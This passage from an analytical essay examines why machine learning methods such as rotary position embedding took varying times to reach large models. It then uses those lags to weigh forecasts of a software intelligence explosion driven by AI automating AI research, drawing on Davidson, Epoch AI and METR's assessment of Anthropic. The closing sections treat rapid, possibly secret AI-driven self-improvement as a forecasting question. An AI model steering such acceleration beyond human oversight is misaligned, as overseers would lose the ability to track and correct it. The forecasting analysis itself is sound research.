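Secrecy about what goes into a model delays the first documented use of a method, which makes the lag look too long, whereas an embargo makes it look too short. This problem has also grown. Stanford HAI found that developers had kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed basic facts, such as parameter counts, for several of their largest models.

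Recent components have lags of a few months, so either error can be larger than the lag. These errors matter much less when comparing the LSTM with the transformer. Even if Google had kept the transformer to itself for six months before June 2017, the wait until GPT-2 would have been 26 months instead of 20, a small fraction of the LSTM's 17 years.

Secrecy weakens the test of the industry explanation more, because the strongest support for that explanation would be a company that invents a method, uses it at once and tells nobody, a case that leaves no public record. Barnett notes that he relied on open models and so excluded innovations that companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic developed and used privately. In-house inventors may therefore give a company a larger head start today than they gave Google in 2017, when anyone could read the transformer paper.

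## Testing a larger, better connected research community as the explanation

The third explanation for shorter lags is that more people now do machine learning research, and that they share papers, code and trained models faster than researchers did in the 1990s. For example, Google's PaLM used rotary position embedding about a year after a small Chinese company published it. That company is not known for frontier training runs, so the usual advantages of an industry laboratory can't explain the speed.

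### Three ways a community could shorten lags

In a larger field, somebody is more likely to try each new idea early. Ideas that are cheap to test should benefit most, because newcomers without much money can test only those. But a growing field also produces more ideas. If every researcher proposes one method a year and tests two by other people, each method gets two tests on average, regardless of the field's size. In that case, extra researchers shorten the time from publication to large-scale use only if they can tell which methods are worth testing.

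Faster circulation of papers and code should shorten every lag by a similar number of months, however much compute the method needs. It can't save more time than publishing a method and hearing about it used to take. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reports a median of 137 days from submission to online publication for 545 journal articles that evaluated language models, a wait that preprints avoid. Even the two years between the LSTM's inception and its journal paper are short compared with the 17 that followed.

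The last mechanism is a shared standard architecture. Most developers of language models now build transformers, so a part that improves one developer's model will probably fit another's. This should speed up the adoption of drop-in components. It should not help methods that would replace the transformer, and may slow their adoption.

### Growth in papers and shared software

The OECD essay on the narrowing of AI research draws on a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues, who found about 100,000 AI papers among 1.8 million articles on arXiv, the main preprint site. About 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018, so researchers had posted more of them in roughly two years than in all the years before. Part of this growth may have come from existing researchers starting to post preprints, so the count does not separate a larger community from a better connected one.

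Most of the growth came too late to explain the transformer's quick rise. When GPT-2 came out in February 2019, at most about 40% of those papers existed. Success at scale also attracts people. For example, the volunteer group EleutherAI formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020 because its founders wanted to build their own GPT-3, according to the group's history of its first year (EleutherAI, 2021).

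Shared software reduced the work of trying a new idea. Researchers who changed a network's design once had to derive the backpropagation calculations for the new part by hand and then program them. Theano, a library from the University of Montreal, automated this in the late 2000s. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in 2017. Hugging Face's Transformers library, begun in 2018, lets users load complete models with a few lines of code.

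Using these libraries still required expertise. According to *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of AI in 4.8 million scientific papers, users of TensorFlow and PyTorch had to understand network design and make many choices themselves. Scientists in other fields typically needed training or a collaborator from computer science.

The dates also rule out the newer libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, as the reason the two famous long waits ended. The wait for backpropagation ended in 2012 and the wait for the LSTM in 2014, before either library was public. Both libraries were available when the transformer appeared, and they may have shortened its lag.

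### Rotary position embedding, from a blog post to LLaMA

Attention by itself ignores word order, so the original transformer added position-dependent numbers to each token's vector. The distance between two words is usually what matters in a sentence, but the model had to compute it from their separate positions.

Rotary position embedding builds the distance between tokens into the comparison of queries and keys. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position m, it turns the arrow by m times a fixed angle. The product of a query and a key depends on the lengths of their arrows and the angle between them, so shifting both tokens by the same number of positions turns both arrows equally and leaves the product unchanged.

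If θ is 10 degrees, the method turns the query at position 7 by 70 degrees and the key at position 4 by 40, which changes the angle between them by 30. The change is the same for positions 107 and 104, because they are also three apart. Each pair of numbers has its own angle, θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) radians, where d is the number of entries in the query and i counts the pairs from zero. Some pairs therefore turn quickly, so even small distances change their angles noticeably, while others turn very slowly. Turning the vectors doesn't change their lengths, so the method is unlikely to make training less stable.

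Jianlin Su, who worked at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen, developed the method and described it on his Chinese-language blog. The table gives the time from his full explanation of the method to its use in Meta's LLaMA.

| Date | Event | Time since the full blog post |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2021 | Su explains the method and releases code and a trained model | None |
| 20 April 2021 | Su and colleagues post an English preprint | 4 weeks |
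| April 2021 | EleutherAI publishes an English explanation, tests and code | About a month |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI releases GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | Under 3 months |
| July 2021 | A paper applies the method to speech recognition | About 4 months |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters | 10 months |
| April 2022 | Google announces PaLM, with 540 billion parameters | About a year |
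| February 2023 | Meta announces LLaMA | 23 months |

Su's own evidence was modest. *Transformer Upgrade Path* (Su, 2021) reported a test on Chinese legal cases, the only Chinese task he had found suitable for measuring performance on long texts. With 512 tokens of each text, his model scored 68.3%, against 68.1% for a similar model with the older position method. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 69.8%. A developer of English-language models could have learned little from these results about whether the method was worth using.

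EleutherAI ran the missing tests by training models on English web text. At about 125 million parameters, the validation loss was 2.759 with rotary embedding and 2.809 with the method used in GPT-3. At about 1.4 billion parameters, the losses were 2.173 and 2.240, and the rotary model learned roughly 30% faster. Rotary embedding also beat the position method of Google's T5 model at both sizes, and it required only 1 to 3% more computation. EleutherAI added it to four open codebases, which let other people repeat the comparison in their own models.

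A single group picked out rotary embedding as a promising idea, rather than many researchers trying everything. A larger field is more likely to include such a group, and the public speedrun contest similarly helped people find and trust Muon. But rotary embedding is a famous success, so we can't tell from its history how often a good method from a small company goes unnoticed.

#### What preprints, code and open weights contributed

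EleutherAI probably did not learn of the method from the preprint. The group had read Su's blog posts, and its reference list records a visit to them on 18 April, two days before the preprint went online. By then the method had attracted wide interest among some Chinese researchers, but an open blog alone had not been enough to carry it across the language barrier. EleutherAI wrote its explanation to bring the method to everyone else.

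The preprint gave the method a full English description that other researchers could cite. By July 2021, *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) had applied it to speech recognition. The preprint's fifth version appeared in November 2023, according to interdb.jp's *17.2. Positional Encoding*. That was nine months after LLaMA came out, and waiting for the final version would have delayed developers by two and a half years.

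Open code made rotary embedding easy to try. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) described the method in the preprint *RoFormer*, and Hugging Face had added their model to its library by the time they revised the preprint in August 2022.

Open-weight models then showed that the method worked at larger sizes. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote that they chose rotary embedding because it had worked well for them in earlier models. Like GPT-J, their model rotated only the first quarter of each vector's dimensions, which early tests had suggested was the best compromise between quality and speed. By the usual estimate, training it took about a sixth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

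In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta named EleutherAI's GPT-Neo as their inspiration for using rotary embedding, although a later review, *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), compares LLaMA's use of it with PaLM's. Other developers in turn copied LLaMA. *TinyLlama* (2024), for example, took rotary embedding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU from Llama. Anyone who fine-tuned LLaMA's weights also got all three without having to choose them.

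So openness seems to have done more to spread rotary embedding after its first tests than to start those tests. It also had less effect on Google, which had the resources to test the method itself. The community may have saved Google some months of searching and checking for PaLM. Two comparable components, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, each took 26 months to reach a large model, about twice as long as rotary embedding. However, three components are too few to establish how much time the community saved.

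#### Where the volunteers got stuck

EleutherAI's history also shows that people and code could not make up for a lack of hardware. By July 2021, the group had software that could train a model of GPT-3's size, but it was waiting for GPUs during a global shortage. The cloud company CoreWeave eventually provided 96 free of charge, enough to train a model with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters.

EleutherAI released the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 and then went quiet. It attributes this mainly to its leaders leaving for other jobs. Its members had been working in their spare time while learning skills for which companies paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A community of volunteers could bring a component to the attention of large developers, but it could not pay for a frontier training run or keep the people who knew how to do one.

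### How a shared architecture helps components and hinders rivals

A standard architecture lets developers reuse one another's training settings as well as code. Black and colleagues could not feasibly search for the best settings at 20 billion parameters, so they took most of them from the GPT-3 paper. They set the learning rate between those of two GPT-3 models, one smaller and one larger than theirs. With an unfamiliar architecture, they would have had to run that search or guess the settings.

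GPT-3 alternates ordinary attention layers with sparse ones. Black and colleagues used ordinary layers throughout because the code was simpler, not because of any difference in how well the two designs predict text.

In her 2020 paper *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. The OECD essay applies this to graphics processors, which were designed for video games but happened to make deep learning much cheaper. Without them, another approach to AI might have prevailed.

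An early lead then grows, because people invest in whatever most others already use. Five years after rotary embedding was introduced, *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) rewrote it to run faster on an NPU, a type of AI chip. The new version uses matrix operations to get the same result without splitting and rejoining each vector. Every such improvement makes the transformer a little more efficient and raises the standard that a competing architecture has to meet. State-space layers, for example, needed new GPU software before they could compete.

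Some components fit more than one architecture, so the effect on rivals isn't always negative. Su pointed out that rotary embedding also works with linear attention, because it changes the queries and keys before the model compares them. Other methods of encoding relative position alter the full table of attention scores, which linear attention doesn't compute.

Klinger and colleagues measured the range of topics in AI papers to see whether research had narrowed more generally. According to the OECD essay, diversity grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to decline from the mid-2010s, even though the number of papers was rising quickly. Research became concentrated on a few influential topics connected with deep learning. Some elite universities, which often work with companies, covered a narrower range of topics than their size would suggest.

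This supports the idea that a larger community doesn't necessarily try a wider range of methods, but it doesn't show that researchers neglected good alternatives. They may have dropped other approaches because those were dead ends, as the essay acknowledges. The study also covered only published work, and it measured topics across AI as a whole rather than counting alternatives to the transformer.

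A shared architecture can lower the average lag even if no kind of method spreads faster. Suppose components take nine months to reach a large model and foundations take four years. If researchers publish equal numbers of each, the average lag is 28.5 months. If components make up 90% of new methods, the average falls to about 13 months. An analyst who did not separate the two groups would conclude that adoption had become more than twice as fast.

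### Why scientists still use older models

Many scientists are years behind in their use of AI models, according to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Since these scientists have the same preprints as machine learning researchers and can download open-weight models, the delay suggests that a large, well-connected community is not enough for fast adoption. The researchers examined 522,248 papers citing 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They used a language model to classify each citation as background, use or customisation, and corrected the totals for its errors.

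In every scientific field, the models in use were on average at least three years old. The average age was 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry, 5.8 in materials science and 6.0 in physics. Scientists also kept to small models. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. In 2015, the average model they adopted was 5.4 times as large as the average model built that year, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one.

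Trišović and colleagues suggest that large models are too expensive and too hard to work with for many scientists. But part of the difference in size must also come from the kind of work. Vision models, which are often small, made up 62% of all use, while about half of the models built were language models. A physicist who sorts images with a small network from 2016 may have no reason to replace it.

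Gabashvili's November 2026 study covers 1,845 journal articles, preprints and other publications that evaluate language models. Researchers who write such papers have a strong reason to use recent models. For each paper, Gabashvili calculated how old the newest model tested was on the day the paper appeared online.

| Year of publication | Papers | Median age of newest model tested | Share published after a successor's release |
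|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 732 | 531 days | 97% |

The rise after 2023 is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. Chatbots based on large language models had only just become popular in 2023, so few papers from that year could have tested an old one. The sources of the data also changed. Existing reviews, which included many medical studies, supplied 177 of the 190 papers from 2023 but only eight of the 732 from 2026. Among papers that Gabashvili found through her own searches, the median delay was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026. The length of the delay is more informative than its trend, since a typical evaluation still appears about a year and a half after the model it tests.

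Slow journals account for less than half of this delay. In articles with a known submission date, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Of the articles published after a successor's release, 81% had also been submitted after it. Preprints tested newer models, with a median age of 218 days at posting. After adjustment for year and source, their models were 109 days newer than those in journal articles at submission, before peer review could have caused any difference. Preprint authors may have worked faster or chosen newer models from the start.

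Other evidence suggests faster uptake. *This Time Is Different* found that generative AI spread across the sciences within months, faster and more evenly than earlier forms of deep learning. The paper attributes this to tools that need little training or help from specialists. Trišović's 2026 study also reported that newer models took less time to reach peak use. These findings are compatible with a high average age of the tools in use, because a new tool can spread quickly among some scientists while many others continue with an old one.

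None of these studies measures how long a method takes to go from publication to large-scale use. For example, someone who used the original LLaMA in 2026 was using a three-year-old model, but rotary embedding had gone from a blog post into that model in less than two years.

Scientists and frontier developers also have different reasons to change methods. A developer starting a new training run has to choose every component anyway, and using a few per cent less compute can save millions of dollars. A scientist usually chooses a model at the start of a study and keeps it so that the results stay comparable. Switching halfway may mean repeating months of work for a small improvement. Many scientists also lack the money or technical help to run the largest models, whereas frontier developers employ engineers to test new methods. A few such developers can adopt a method at scale while most of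 the research community still uses an older one.

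## Using past lags to forecast research done by AI systems

Frontier developers already use AI systems for part of their research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI can do all of this research, a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Computing power is harder to multiply because every increase takes chips, electricity and data centres. If research effort grows much faster than computing power, the effect on lags depends on how much of each lag is spent on work rather than on waiting for hardware.

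### The parts of a lag

A method goes through discovery, tests in larger and larger models, and engineering for a big training run before it reaches large-scale use. Some methods also have to wait until a large enough run is affordable. Discovery comes before publication, so the lag includes only the testing, the engineering and any wait. Faster discovery alone can even lengthen the lag, because a method published earlier may still have to wait for the same computers.

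Testing takes both labour and compute. Moonshot's researchers had to work out why Muon did less well in larger models, then train more models to test the remedy. Engineering is mostly labour. Mixture of experts needed software that could split a model across many chips, and Mamba needed a new GPU program. AI systems that write good code could plausibly have produced both sooner. Extra researchers can't speed up chip deliveries, but they may find ways for a method to use fewer chips.

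A hypothetical method has a lag of 36 months, with 12 months of testing, 12 of engineering and 12 of waiting for affordable compute to double twice. If AI systems speed up all the testing and engineering by a factor of s, the lag becomes 24/s + 12 months. If compute also takes twice as long to double, the lag becomes 24/s + 24 months. Assuming that all the testing speeds up by s is generous, because some tests need a lot of compute.

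| Speed of testing and engineering | Lag if compute grows as before | Lag if compute takes twice as long to double |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 months | 48 months |
| 2 times | 24 months | 36 months |
| 10 times | 14.4 months | 26.4 months |
| Unlimited | 12 months | 24 months |

Even unlimited labour can't shorten the original lag by more than a factor of three, and a tenfold speed-up achieves most of that reduction. Working twice as fast only makes up for the slower growth of compute. But researchers could cut the 12-month wait to six months by halving the compute the method needs, because compute would then have to double only once instead of twice.

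Real lags are harder to divide between labour and waiting. RLHF took 55 months to become OpenAI's default for paying developers, and the first 35 of those passed before OpenAI had GPT-3, the base model it needed. If researchers had worked ten times as fast in the remaining 20 months, the lag would still have been 37 months. Mixture of experts took 48 months, and software work and repairs accounted for much more of that delay. If three-quarters of it was labour, the same speed-up would have cut the lag to about 16 months. Both estimates are rough, partly because some of the 35 months before GPT-3 also went into research.

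More researchers also produce more methods to test. Suppose a company can do 20 medium-sized trial runs a month and its AI researchers raise the number of promising methods from 20 to 200 a month. Unless somebody can pick out the best ones in small experiments, the company must leave nine-tenths of them untested or let a queue build up. This is often difficult. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

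### How far labour can replace compute

The larger dispute is whether AI systems could keep improving AI methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics argue that progress would stall for lack of compute. Tom Davidson replied to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Both sides use the same formula from economics:

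Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal one today. The number α sets the relative weight of compute and labour, and Davidson assumes it is 0.5. The two sides disagree about ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ) times K. At ρ = −0.4, that ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times today's pace. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling, and there is none for positive ρ either. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. The pace has a ceiling only if σ is below one.

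We calculated the pace for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed:

| Value of ρ | Where it comes from | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Near the low end of economists' estimates | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | US manufacturing, used by Epoch AI | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | Low end of Davidson's likely range | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
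| 0 | High end of Davidson's likely range | 3.2 | 32 | None |

A post from Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes, took its value from a 2014 study of labour and capital in American factories. The post concluded that any software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. In the studies behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, whereas AI systems doing research might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much AI progress would speed up if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six.

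He also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Researchers can also stop bad experiments early and extrapolate from smaller ones.

Finally, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because it would apply even to an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would allow a large acceleration before compute became the main constraint.

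### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity σ directly. They collected figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to this by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes.

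The first model gives σ = 2.58, far above the threshold of one. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages as models grew, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

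The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the figures for research compute are mostly assumed. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which the second model depends on. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

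Davidson has a historical argument against the second model. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a fair point but thinks it overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. A leading company may now test an idea on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is tiny next to its main training run but far more than most researchers had a few years ago, and it may be enough to reveal a method that only works at scale. On this view, companies have avoided the bottleneck because their medium-sized experiments kept growing, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of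 chips.

### Gains that depend on larger training runs

Scale-dependent methods could create a second bottleneck even if experiments were free. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, so a developer that stops enlarging its training runs gets no further increase in that advantage.

This affects r, which forecasters call the returns to software research. Each doubling of all the research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of training by 2^r. If AI systems were improving their own software, progress would speed up over time with r above one and gradually slow down with r below one.

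If research effort doubled while efficiency rose fourfold, a forecaster would calculate that r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is 2. But if efficiency would have risen only 1.7-fold without larger training runs, the true r is about 0.8, and the forecast changes from explosive progress to a slowdown.

Epoch AI thinks that existing estimates of r make this mistake, but also that many of them assume too little progress. Those estimates assume that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The Epoch AI essay's guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The two corrections would move the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

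Past lags seem to support the sceptics, because the methods with the largest gains were the ones that needed scale. Josephson estimates that methods needing scale account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains. However, nearly all the examples he could find were the transformer and methods derived from it, so the pattern is closer to one case than to a general law.

Recent progress fits the scale-dependent account less well. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a likelier explanation. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that progress depended less on scale. If AI researchers can keep improving training data and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, they may not need ever larger runs. But better data might help most at large scale.

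The two sides' odds are closer than one would expect from their arguments. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion that raises effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better software) at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. The Epoch AI essay, whose author expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size in a year.

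### Evidence from AI systems that do research

AlphaEvolve is an AI agent from Google DeepMind in which language models write and revise programs, and automatic tests score each version. When Google announced it in May 2025, the company was already using some of its discoveries. According to Whitfill and Wu, these included algorithmic advances that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 70 separate gains of that size. The measured lag for this improvement is zero, because Google was using it before making it public. Engineers can check a change of this kind by timing it, so AlphaEvolve is weak evidence of how quickly AI could test a new architecture.

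*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes much broader evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration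 to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration, and found no shortage of compute or data holding the company back. But METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. The acceleration therefore seems to come mainly from AI helping human researchers rather than inventing major training methods by itself.

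In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warned that progress might not have sped up as much on messier work as on well-specified tasks that computers or language models can grade automatically. Readers also can't check the assessment's central argument, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

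### From faster progress to research labour

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, their pace has to more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if training compute originally supplied a third of the progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it supplied half, three times as fast.

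To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the increase in pace. In her simple model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, which corresponds to ρ = 0 in the formula above. The pace then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the current figure is nearer ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

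In the hypothetical 36-month lag, making labour ten times faster would leave 14.4 months, of which 12 are the wait for compute. Companies would adopt methods much faster, but more labour could not shorten most of the remaining lag.

METR's finding doesn't show whether Epoch AI's or Davidson's values of ρ are right, because they all imply nearly the same result so far. With ten times the labour, software progress should be 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish the two. The finding is evidence against a ρ as low as −1, at which software progress could at most double in speed, however much labour was added.

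Davidson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the result rules out the strongest bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, but not a bottleneck that takes effect somewhat later, which he had always considered more plausible. The result also does not show how fast progress would be if developers could no longer enlarge their training runs. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

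A more serious problem is that compute for experiments may also have grown. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By our calculation, making progress 2.5 times as fast then takes 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only three times if it doubles. Tadepalli estimates that counting this growth in compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

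He infers the increase partly from the company's incentives. If he is right, though, Anthropic's recent progress is not an example of labour multiplying while compute stays fixed, so it can't show how well AI researchers would do without new chips.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that making people faster at their tasks raises research output by a smaller proportion, because labour is only one part of research. In their model, Anthropic would still reach self-sustaining acceleration if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. They stress that they are highly uncertain about many of the numbers behind this threshold.

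### Why past lags are an uncertain guide

Since 2012, the number of machine learning researchers, the size of training runs and the budgets of large companies have grown together, so past lags can't show the effect of one growing alone. In particular, research labour has never multiplied in machine learning while compute stood still.

The closest precedents differ on how much a shortage of chips holds developers back. EleutherAI's volunteers had software that could train a model of GPT-3's size but had to wait for GPUs. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, yet the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, according to Josephson. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. However, the methods that helped DeepSeek most, such as mixture of experts, work best at scale.

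The causes of delay have also changed. Much of backpropagation's lag may have been due to inadequate hardware, but two of the three slow cases since 2012 were held up mainly by missing software or by flaws in the method that had to be fixed. AI systems that do research may therefore shorten future lags by more than the history of backpropagation would suggest. The third slow case, RLHF, depended on models that nobody could yet afford to train, and a future method could too. We have too few cases to say how common such methods will be.

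Companies may also keep the fastest cases secret. Automated researchers could find a method, test it and put it into a training run within weeks, without anyone writing a paper. The data on lags could then show no acceleration even if the leading companies were adopting new methods many times faster than before.
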